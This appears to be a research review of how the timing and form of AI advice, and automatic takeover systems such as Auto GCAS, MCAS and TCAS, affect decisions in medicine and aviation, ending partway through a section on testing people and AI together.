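In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested AI support for decisions that doctors have to make in about two minutes. The 35 participants, nearly all of them doctors, came from six US health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. A recording lasting 73 to 108 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings. Participants then had 30 more seconds to finish choosing the child's treatments. The researchers analysed two of these choices, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

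Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the patient's information as the voice reported it and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, after the report ended, the same display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two treatments. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
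|---|---|---|
| Information, compared with no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means correct decisions were more likely. Without support, participants were right about 55 per cent of the time, so an odds ratio of 1.80 would raise accuracy to about 69 per cent.

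Participants did significantly better than with no support only when the display included recommendations. But their results did not differ significantly from those with information alone, so the experiment can't establish that the recommendations caused the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions with this display, participants had moved on to the next case before the recommendations appeared. The answers participants settled on while the voice was still speaking were also more accurate in these cases (64 per cent) than in cases with information alone (55 per cent). The two displays were identical up to that point, so part of the improvement probably came from something other than the recommendations, perhaps chance.

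Participants usually kept their answers when a recommendation conflicted with them. When a correct recommendation appeared after participants had chosen a wrong answer, they corrected the answer 15 times and kept it 51 times. Wrong recommendations did little damage for the same reason, and participants switched to a wrong answer only twice. Some participants said a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think, while 12 of the 35 said they ignored the recommendations.

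Mastrianni and colleagues identify a trade-off between accuracy and time. An early recommendation can still influence the decision but is more likely to be wrong because the AI has less information. A later one is more accurate but may arrive after the team has started on a plan. In about half of the decisions, participants first chose an answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before they heard the examination findings.

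A designer can weigh the accuracy of advice against the number of doctors it reaches before they decide. Suppose that doctors who have already decided keep their answer, which is right 56 per cent of the time, and that undecided doctors follow the advice. Early advice is right 70 per cent of the time and reaches 80 of 100 doctors before they decide. Late advice is right 85 per cent of the time but reaches only 30. Early advice would then lead to about 67 correct decisions, and late advice to about 65.

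early: 80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.56 ≈ 67 correct decisions

late: 30 × 0.85 + 70 × 0.56 ≈ 65 correct decisions

The early advice gives slightly better results even though it is less accurate. If it were right less than about 67 per cent of the time, waiting would be better. A full comparison would also count the harm from delayed treatment and from work started because of wrong early advice, such as preparing blood for a patient who doesn't need it.

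An assistant can also support the user throughout by organising information as it arrives and adding a recommendation once it has enough. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it could estimate how likely a missing test result is to change the recommendation and how long the result will take. The team could then decide whether to wait.

### Advice only after a contradiction

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to delay advice. Non-experts recruited online in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

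In one experiment, 86 people did the task without AI, with the AI's answer shown beside the photographs, and with the AI's answer shown only if it contradicted their own first answer. The study's percentages for the last condition work out to the following results per 1,000 pairs.

| | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the AI at first, so no advice appeared | 827 correct | 19 wrong |
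| AI contradicted the participant, who switched | 58 correct | 9 wrong |
| AI contradicted the participant, who did not switch | 40 wrong | 47 correct |

The participants' first answers were right for about 883 of the 1,000 pairs, and their final answers were right for 932. When they saw the AI's answer from the start, they were right for about 923. Both forms of advice were significantly better than no AI but did not differ significantly from each other.

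The delay changed which errors people made. With advice from the start, participants rejected correct advice 56 times per 1,000 pairs and accepted wrong advice 21 times. With advice only after a contradiction, those figures fell to 40 and 9. But in 19 other cases, the participant had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. Participants therefore ended up with the AI's wrong answer 28 times instead of 21, a significant difference.

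Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism matters more than speed. The 19 shared errors are a reason for caution. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI that gave advice only when it disagreed would also have left unchallenged the errors the pharmacists shared with it. A designer who chooses this timing needs another way to find shared errors, such as having a second person check a random sample of the cases in which the user and the AI agreed.

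In another experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either automatically or only when they asked for it. When they had to ask, they did so for 26.5 per cent of the pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed advice more often when they had requested it, probably because they asked when they were unsure and so had little basis for rejecting it. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice that would have helped.

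A third experiment, with 77 participants, always showed the AI's answer but let people request a score for how similar the faces were. People who asked for the score tended to distrust the AI's answer, even when it was right. People's reasons for making a request therefore depend on what the assistant offers. They asked for an answer when they were undecided and for supporting detail when they were sceptical.

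### Why two studies of medical experts disagree

Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, asked physicians to diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Physicians who received AI advice after making their own diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate. Physicians who received advice afterward also studied the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

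Fogliato and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from withholding an AI's advice until users had recorded their own answers. The researchers asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those it rated at 60 per cent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this advice from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. Accuracy was 91 per cent in the first group and 90 per cent in the second, while the AI alone scored 94 per cent.

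This is weak evidence that advice given beforehand is better. The difference was not significant, and a study of 19 people could easily miss or exaggerate a small effect. Only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent. The results do conflict on advice given afterwards, which clearly helped the physicians but did not help the radiologists.

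When the AI's advice appeared after the radiologists had answered, they revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the advice. This reluctance to revise limited how many errors the advice could correct.

The way the AI presented its advice may explain this reluctance. The veterinary AI gave a flag and a percentage but no reasons. Yin's physicians could examine the AI's reasoning, and having to think aloud may have encouraged them to do so. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Physicians who made their own diagnosis and then saw an AI's evidence moved strongly towards its view. Those who used the AI throughout agreed with it less and were no less accurate, so advice given before people form a judgement does not always anchor them more than advice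 given afterwards.

Another possible explanation is how often the AI was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed the findings on which experts usually agree. When the AI was right, radiologists were correct 96 per cent of the time with advice before and 94 per cent with advice after. When it was wrong, they were correct 62 and 66 per cent of the time, respectively. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, advice before gives more correct answers when

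0.96*a* + 0.62(1 − *a*) > 0.94*a* + 0.66(1 − *a*)

*a* > 0.04 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 0.67

On these figures, giving advice beforehand is better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The differences are too uncertain to treat this as a general threshold, but the calculation shows why advice beforehand can work better when the AI is more accurate. If Yin's physicians received wrong advice more often, that could help explain the conflict.

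The harm from anchoring also depends on which judgements it affects. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, radiologists reported it 76 per cent of the time if the advice came first and 65 per cent if it came afterwards. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have examined critical findings more carefully regardless of what the AI showed.

Time pressure probably does not explain the conflict, since the radiologists worked at their own pace and averaged about 190 seconds per image with either placement. It can still affect which placement works best. Mastrianni and colleagues review two experiments, by Rastogi and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, which suggest that people in a hurry stick to whichever answer comes first. They move away too little from a wrong AI answer if they see it before deciding, and they are less willing to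 accept the AI's correction if they decide first.

In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, the third in the same review, people under time pressure responded faster when advice came before their initial decision than when it came after, with similar accuracy. None of the three experiments used experts, so they do not show how an experienced emergency team would respond.

The evidence best fits the explanation that advice given after users have decided for themselves works when they have both the time and a reason to reconsider. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same radiologists the AI's flags after they have made their own judgement, with and without the reasons for those flags.

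Users' preferences are a poor guide to when advice should appear. The radiologists found the AI useful for 36 per cent of images when its advice came before and 17 per cent when it came after, but their accuracy was almost the same. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people used an AI to count brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their undercounting was about 24 percentage points lower when they used it as a later quality check than when they used it from the start. Many still preferred using it from the start because they felt it made them more efficient and confident.

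### Help that nobody asked for

All of these placements except advice on request let the assistant give advice uninvited. Even useful help can be unwelcome if it makes users feel that the assistant doubts their competence, a feeling that Harari and Amir (2025) call self-threat in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. In their first experiment, 761 US workers imagined preparing a client presentation while an AI or a colleague either helped on request or offered help unprompted. Threat ratings averaged 2.70 for unsolicited help from the AI, compared with 2.37 for requested help.

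A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission first would make AI help less threatening. The average threat rating was 2.47 when the worker requested help, 2.93 when the AI offered to help and 2.84 when it produced a draft without permission. The last two did not differ significantly, so a "Would you like help?" box may not make an interruption more welcome.

Workers who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help and less likely to expect to use the AI again. However, the type of help had a small effect on threat, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in the second experiment. The workers also responded to a written scenario about an office task, not to a real assistant in safety-critical work. A pilot may resent an unrequested collision warning much less than unrequested help with a presentation slide.

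Users may accept unrequested help more readily if they decide in advance when it should arrive. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting help with sliding-block puzzles, using 66 participants. They either pressed a button for help or set a timer to deliver it after a chosen period of inactivity. Performance was similar, but people who used the timer viewed the AI more favourably. In urgent work, inactivity is an unreliable sign that someone needs help, because a surgeon who pauses may be concentrating on a difficult step.

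The timing of advice also affects how users respond to it. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 software developers for five days as an assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of suggestions that arrived at boundaries in their work, such as just after they had saved a set of changes, but dismissed 62 per cent of those that arrived mid-task, such as after they had declined an edit. They took 45 seconds to interpret well-timed unrequested suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for suggestions they had asked for.

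The developers may have been more receptive at boundaries, but the suggestions they received there may also have been easier to use. Engagement does not show that a suggestion was correct or improved the code. The software development in this study was also not safety-critical, and a developer can usually postpone a suggestion without harming anyone. A hospital system can hold a reminder to update a patient's records until the nurse finishes a task, but it has to show a warning about a tenfold overdose immediately.

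### Patients' trust in doctors who use AI

The placement of advice also affects people who never use the assistant. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the public in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first study, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when the doctor used an AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

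In the second study, with 570 people, the researchers also varied whether the doctor assessed the case independently before looking at the AI's output. Trust in decisions supported by a diagnostic AI averaged 4.87 when the doctor consulted it from the start and 5.35 when the doctor judged first, compared with 5.17 without AI. When the AI only highlighted features, the order made almost no difference (5.51 and 5.54).

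Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many feared that doctors would rely too heavily on a suggested diagnosis, and some wanted the AI to serve as an independent second opinion. Their trust therefore depended on seeing that the doctor judged independently, so having the doctor judge first can reassure only patients who know about it.

This extra trust may not be deserved. The scenarios did not say whether the AI or the doctor was right, so participants responded to the procedure and not to its results. Yin's findings suggest that the procedure can improve diagnoses, but it did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses. A hospital that advertises "doctor first, AI second" should check that its doctors reconsider their decisions when the AI disagrees.

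The effect on patients' behaviour is also uncertain. With a diagnostic AI, participants were not significantly more willing to follow the doctor's advice when the doctor had judged first (5.67 versus 5.38). Most participants were young, and all responded to imaginary visits. Every scenario ended with a worrying result that called for treatment, which may have made people willing to follow the advice however the doctor had reached it.

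### Matching the placement to the work

A design team can narrow the choice by considering how much time users have, how well they judge cases alone and how much harm an interruption does. The table's starting points for testing are inferred from the experiments, most of which tested only one of these factors. The team should choose a placement for each type of message, because one assistant may need to give both urgent warnings and routine reminders.

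| Placement | Time pressure | User's expertise | Cost of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user judges | High, if reliable advice is ready in time | Users are less accurate than the AI on these cases | High once work has begun |
| After the user judges | Low enough for the user to reconsider | Users can judge alone and weigh the AI's reasons | Low, because users must reopen each case |
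| Only on disagreement | Low enough to resolve a conflict | Users are skilled and seldom make the same mistakes as the AI | Moderate, if disagreements are rare |
| On request | Low enough for the user to ask and read | Users can recognise when they need help | High, if a missed request would do little harm |
| At a natural break | Low, because the advice must be able to wait | Any level | High during the task and low at the break |

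## Limiting what the system may do when it takes control

Some systems take control when the user cannot respond to a warning, for example when a fighter pilot has blacked out in a hard turn. Nobody can then reject a bad intervention before it happens, so designers have to limit in advance when the system may act, how much it may do and how it gives control back.

### Three ranked rules

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or loss of consciousness.

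In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain why warnings had not solved the problem. False alarms reduced pilots' trust, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and even an alert pilot could misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues cite a US defence analysis from 2005–06 finding that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite the many ground warning systems added.

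The designers of Auto GCAS followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's main purpose. A crash is so much worse than a needless pull-up that the cost rule for warnings would favour acting on a slight suspicion, but pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and then it protects nobody. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

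### The nuisance budget

Auto GCAS projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain and calculates whether a recovery will soon be necessary. Its designers had to find out how late it must take control to avoid nuisance activations, which are automatic actions that the user considers unneeded or premature. Earlier projects had tried to define that point by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team measured it in time.

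In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, which helped the researchers identify recoveries that had begun sooner or later than the pilot intended. The results showed the latest moment at which pilots would recover by themselves. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest recovery would still clear the ground. It was about 1.5 seconds.

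Suppose a jet will hit a ridge in 10 seconds if it stays on its path, and that the hardest recovery must begin within 6 seconds to clear the ridge. The window for taking control is then:

latest safe start = 6.0 seconds from now

earliest acceptable start = 6.0 − 1.5 = 4.5 seconds from now

A takeover after 3 seconds would be a nuisance, because the pilot might still be planning to pull up, and one after 6.5 seconds would be too late.

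The budget also limits how wrong the system's calculations can be. Niedober and colleagues describe the 1.5 seconds as the allowance for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted recovery. In the example, the system acts after 4.5 seconds. If its errors total 1.2 seconds, the true deadline could be as early as 4.8 seconds and the jet still clears the ridge, but if they total 1.8 seconds, the deadline could be 4.2 seconds and the jet could crash. Acting earlier would restore the margin but would take control from pilots who were about to pull up, so the designer would need a better map or better sensors instead.

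A budget in seconds adapts to speed, unlike a fixed distance. In 1.5 seconds, a jet covers 375 metres at 250 metres per second but only 150 metres at 100 metres per second. A system that always acted 375 metres before the last safe point would take over from the pilot of the slower jet more than two seconds too early.

### The cue, the manoeuvre and the return of control

The system warns pilots before it takes over. When it detects a possible collision, two chevrons appear at the left and right of the display in front of the pilot and move towards each other. They meet when 1.5 seconds remain, and the system then begins its recovery. The pilot can keep control throughout by pulling up before they meet.

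The aircraft always recovers the same way. It rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 G, or five times the normal force of gravity. Pilots learn this manoeuvre in training, so they can recognise what the aircraft is doing. The hard pull-up also lets the recovery start later than a gentler one could. Niedober and colleagues found that pilots accept an automatic recovery only if it is both "aggressive" and "timely".

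Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft has avoided the threat. It has no authority to choose a new route or continue the mission, so even an unneeded activation is brief. But if the pilot is still unconscious when the recovery ends, the aircraft may descend again, and the system would have to detect a new threat and recover again.

### What pilots said about trust

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of Auto GCAS. The pilots' trust depended most on the lack of false alarms, but also on the system's reliability, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre. Designers had built the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind, and the test pilots had seen it work in flight.

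*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives more detail on these pilots and is part of the same project. Eleven pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was, both at first and after gaining experience. They tended to start with less trust than they thought its capability warranted and to end up only slightly below that level. Because the pilots supplied both measurements, the graph shows that their trust came to match their opinion of the system. That opinion could still have been wrong, so their trust may not have been calibrated to what the system could actually do.

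Trust in the system also raised the danger that pilots would take more risks. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Concern about such risk-taking also divided pilots over the chevrons. Some valued the chance to recover before the system acted, while others feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Development test pilots typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots typically wanted them on.

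Riskier flying could cancel the system's benefit. Suppose pilots would have ten ground collisions per million flight hours without the system, and that it prevents 98 per cent of them, leaving 0.2. Dangerous approaches would have to become 50 times as common to bring the total back to ten. But aggressive flying could also create situations that the system handles less well. If the system prevented only 80 per cent of collisions, dangerous approaches would only have to become five times as common (10 × 5 × 0.2 = 10).

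Some pilots made the opposite mistake of thinking that Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they themselves were too competent to need it. Koltai and colleagues warn that this attitude could lead pilots not to use the system.

Later evidence comes from F-16 pilots who used Auto GCAS in ordinary service. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed these pilots during the first year of a field study and concluded that the pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately. Reports of saved lives informed that trust, and pilots tended to blame faults on hardware. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation. This matters because fear of embarrassment could have led them to switch the system off. As in the earlier interviews, the researchers found that the cue could change how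 pilots flew.

Interviews can reveal a risk like this one but cannot measure it, because a pilot may not notice a gradual change in flying habits or may not want to admit one. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their test pilots had helped to develop the system and may have been biased in its favour, and that interviews cannot establish what caused the pilots' trust. They propose a simulator experiment in which some pilots see the chevrons and others do not, with altitude as one of the measures. Recordings from real flights before and after the system's introduction would also help, provided the missions were similar.

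The evidence that Auto GCAS reduces harm is stronger than the evidence about its effect on flying habits. According to Hobbs and Li, it has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since its introduction in 2014. That count does not include any accidents that riskier flying may have caused.

### A version for small aircraft

NASA has adapted the system for small private aircraft, whose pilots have far more fatal accidents than airline pilots. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites research suggesting that such a system could prevent up to 26 per cent of these fatal accidents.

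A light aircraft cannot copy the F-16's recovery. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 G, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), another report for the FAA. Level flight already takes 1 G, so a 5-G pull leaves about 4 G to bend the path upwards, while a 2-G pull leaves only 1 G. At the same speed and angle of descent, the gentler pull loses about four times as much height and has to start earlier, perhaps before the pilot would have acted. NASA's version reduces this problem by considering climbing turns to the left and right as well as a straight climb. It can wait as long as at least one of the three would still avoid the ground.

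Hook and colleagues measured protection and nuisance separately. For protection, they simulated more than 60,000 randomly chosen combinations of flight conditions and terrain. The system's overall protection rate was 98.45 per cent. It was lowest for climbing turns to the left (96.61 per cent) and highest for climbing turns to the right (98.78 per cent). Many failures happened in steep mountains near the minimum flying speed. Real pilots do not meet these conditions at random, so the share of real collisions the system prevents could be higher or lower than the simulated rate.

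To measure how often the system would take control unnecessarily, the researchers used position broadcasts from real flights around Van Nuys airport in California to reconstruct the movements of Cessna 172s, a common light aircraft. They calculated when the system would have activated. It would have done so at least once in 34 per cent of 8,241 flight segments, and 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour. Most activations would have been near runways, where pilots intentionally fly close to the ground.

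The figure of 34 per cent overstates the share of flights with a true nuisance activation. On one training flight, a pilot practised emergency landings away from recorded runways, and the researchers judged several of the activations warranted. Errors in the recorded altitude also set off a few. Even so, the system would have interrupted many ordinary landings.

To guard against this, the system already suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March 2021 data, suppression cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of flight segments with no activations from 40 to 66 per cent. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, as aircraft lined up to land.

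Measuring only protection would have hidden the problem, because a system that takes control far too early can still avoid every collision. In the simulations, most activations began while the aircraft was still comfortably clear of the terrain, so the system could probably wait longer in many cases and still recover in time.

LeClair and colleagues reported few nuisance activations when they tested a NASA version in a real aircraft, but their 53 flights totalled only 61.3 hours. They proposed a target of no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours of cruising flight at 1,000 feet or more above mountainous ground. Even if the flights had produced no nuisance activations, the true rate could have been as high as one per 20 hours (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ 61.3 per hour). Confirming the target would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation.

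### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks what a complex controller is doing and overrides it only when necessary for safety. The controller in an F-16 is the pilot, but it can also be a neural network, which has too many interacting parts for engineers to predict everything it will do. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near future, because engineers can understand and verify the monitor even when they cannot do the same for the controller.

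The monitor enforces only the limits its designers wrote down, and it depends on its sensors. A monitor that prevents collisions with the ground will not stop a controller from using up the fuel. It also will not prevent a collision with a new radio mast that is missing from its map.

Shields and control barrier functions are two ways to build such a monitor. A shield checks each action the controller could take next and blocks any that would break a safety rule. Suppose a patient may receive at most 100 milligrams of a drug per day and has already had 92. If an automated pump can give a further 5, 10 or 20 milligrams, the shield leaves only the 5-milligram dose available. That dose may still be a poor one, but it can't take the patient over the daily limit.

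A control barrier function suits systems that move continuously, such as aircraft. It uses a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In a simple version, the rule is:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Here *α* is a positive number that sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. Suppose *h* is an aircraft's distance from a danger zone and *α* is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may close the distance at up to 200 metres per second when it is 2,000 metres away, 50 at 500 metres, and zero at the edge. An aircraft flying straight at the zone at 100 metres per second can continue until it is 1,000 metres away, and then has to start turning. At each moment, the monitor interferes as little as possible by choosing the permitted command closest to the controller's intended one.

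Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, tested this method in a flight simulator. The 28 participants played an intelligence analyst who identified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range. One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around the enemy ships. The other version planned its own route around these ships and used control barrier functions to stay out of range.

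With the barriers, there was less damage, mainly when there were many ships, but missions took longer. The barriers may also have left participants less aware of their surroundings. With many ships, 44.4 per cent answered a question about the situation correctly after flying with the barriers, compared with 70.3 per cent after flying without them. However, the questions differed. Participants who had flown without barriers had to say how many red ships had appeared, while those who had flown with them had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may have been harder. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how much participants looked at the control station.

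The barriers sometimes failed when there were many ships. If several danger zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, no command could satisfy every limit at once. The automated pilot gave no warning when this happened and kept flying towards the enemy, so the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and changed course. Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the system less afterwards. They were still willing to let it navigate in open areas but not close to enemy ships.

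Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this loss of trust as better calibration, since the system was unreliable close to the enemy. But participants learned about the weakness only by suffering the damage. A better system would tell the user when it had found no safe command and switch to a tested backup manoeuvre, such as turning back the way it came. It could also warn the user as the number of safe options fell, while there was still time to take over.

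### When the safeguard creates the danger

A system that takes control can cause accidents as well as prevent them. LeClair and colleagues recommend judging it by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

The numerator of the risk ratio includes collisions that the system could never have prevented, those it tried and failed to prevent, and those it caused. Suppose pilots would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, they have ten in situations it does not cover, five that it tries but fails to prevent, and two that it causes. The risk ratio is 17 ÷ 100, or 0.17. If the system caused 90 collisions instead of two, the ratio would be 1.05 and pilots would be safer without it, even though it still prevented 85.

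LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance activation, which is early but harmless, from an erroneous one, which has no obvious reason or results from a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. They propose that erroneous activations should create a collision risk at most once per 100,000 flight hours in cruise and once per 10,000 flight hours near airports.

These limits could allow enough dangerous activations to cancel the system's safety benefit. Small private aircraft in the US had about 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019. If the system prevented 26 per cent of them, it would avoid about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. Dangerous activations at the rate allowed in cruising flight would cancel that benefit if about one in four ended in a fatal crash. At the rate allowed near airports, one in 40 would be enough.

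The proposed limits are therefore safe only if pilots can nearly always recover from a dangerous activation. LeClair and colleagues call for clear alerts and a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately. They also assume that the autopilot keeps its own limits on how fast it moves the controls, whatever the collision system commands.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without such limits. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack became too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted. Boeing added it because the new model's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack.

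The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Each activation could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could activate again. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

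The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, allowing only one activation stops repeated movements from adding up, and limiting the movement leaves the pilots able to recover if the other protections fail. This last limit matters because a sensor comparison can also fail. On Qantas flight 72, false data got past a filter that compared three sensors. With only two, the software cannot determine which one is wrong when they disagree, so it has to switch itself off and the pilots lose its help.

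LeClair and colleagues draw on the FAA's review of the 737 MAX to argue that developers must show that a safety system prevents accidents and also look for accidents it could cause in otherwise safe flight. They recommend running large numbers of simulations, because flight tests alone are unlikely to reveal rare failures.

### Switching the safeguard off near the ground

Designers can also limit a system by blocking it in situations where its interventions would often be wrong. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which first announces nearby traffic and then, if a collision seems likely, commands the pilots to climb or descend. The pilots normally carry out the command themselves, but they train to follow it at once, so they have little more choice than if the system acted automatically.

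TCAS stops giving commands to avoid traffic when a descending aircraft is below about 900 feet above the ground. A command to descend there could fly the aircraft into terrain, and aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other in normal operations. The pilots may still hear that there is traffic nearby.

On 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport when it collided with a US Army helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the jet's crew heard the announcement "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, far below the height at which TCAS stops giving commands.

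TCAS therefore worked as its designers intended, but the rule that protected crews from dangerous or unneeded commands also kept the system from giving its strongest form of help to a flight that needed it. A command might still not have prevented the collision, since the pilots would have needed time to respond and the jet was low, slow and ready to land.

Suppressing ground collision warnings near runways involves the same trade-off. Hook and colleagues suggest replacing the rectangles with a wider zone around each airstrip. This would remove more nuisance activations, but an aircraft about to hit a hill inside the zone would lose its protection. Before making this change, a designer should count how many of the activations it would remove were warranted.

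A narrower block may keep more of the protection. Near the ground, for example, a system could block commands to descend but allow commands to climb. Suppose, over 50 million landings, this change would prevent one collision but add 2,000 unneeded commands to climb. It would reduce harm only if fewer than one in 2,000 of those commands led to an equally serious accident, such as a collision with another aircraft above.

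## Helping the user catch wrong advice

When an assistant only advises, the last safeguard is often the user, who is supposed to notice and reject wrong advice. Clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, so designers cannot assume that users will catch them.

### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a large test of how well people check AI advice, run by the university's engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. They recruited 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past patients as if monitoring them remotely. For each patient, they saw vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, then rated their concern from 0 to 10.

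Participants worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations highlighting the relevant data, or with both.

Participants did well if they gave high ratings of concern to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports the AI's effect as a percentage of how well participants separated the two groups without it. For example, if nurses without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others an average of 3, the gap is 4 points. A 60 per cent improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, while a 100 per cent loss closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the groups. A 120 per cent loss makes the gap −0.8, which means nurses are more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger.

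Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Nurses could easily assess some of the patients the algorithm got wrong, but those who saw its misleading predictions got these patients wrong too.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Shown alone, annotations helped and hurt as the predictions did, but less. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A different design might give the annotations more influence, but the study did not test one.

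The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patients. The researchers do not blame laziness, and telling users to be more careful will not help if they cannot see what is wrong.

The study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. The losses of about 100 per cent occurred when the AI performed worst, and only ten cases covered the whole range of its performance. The study shows that the human check can fail completely, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen on a ward.

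### Testing people and AI together

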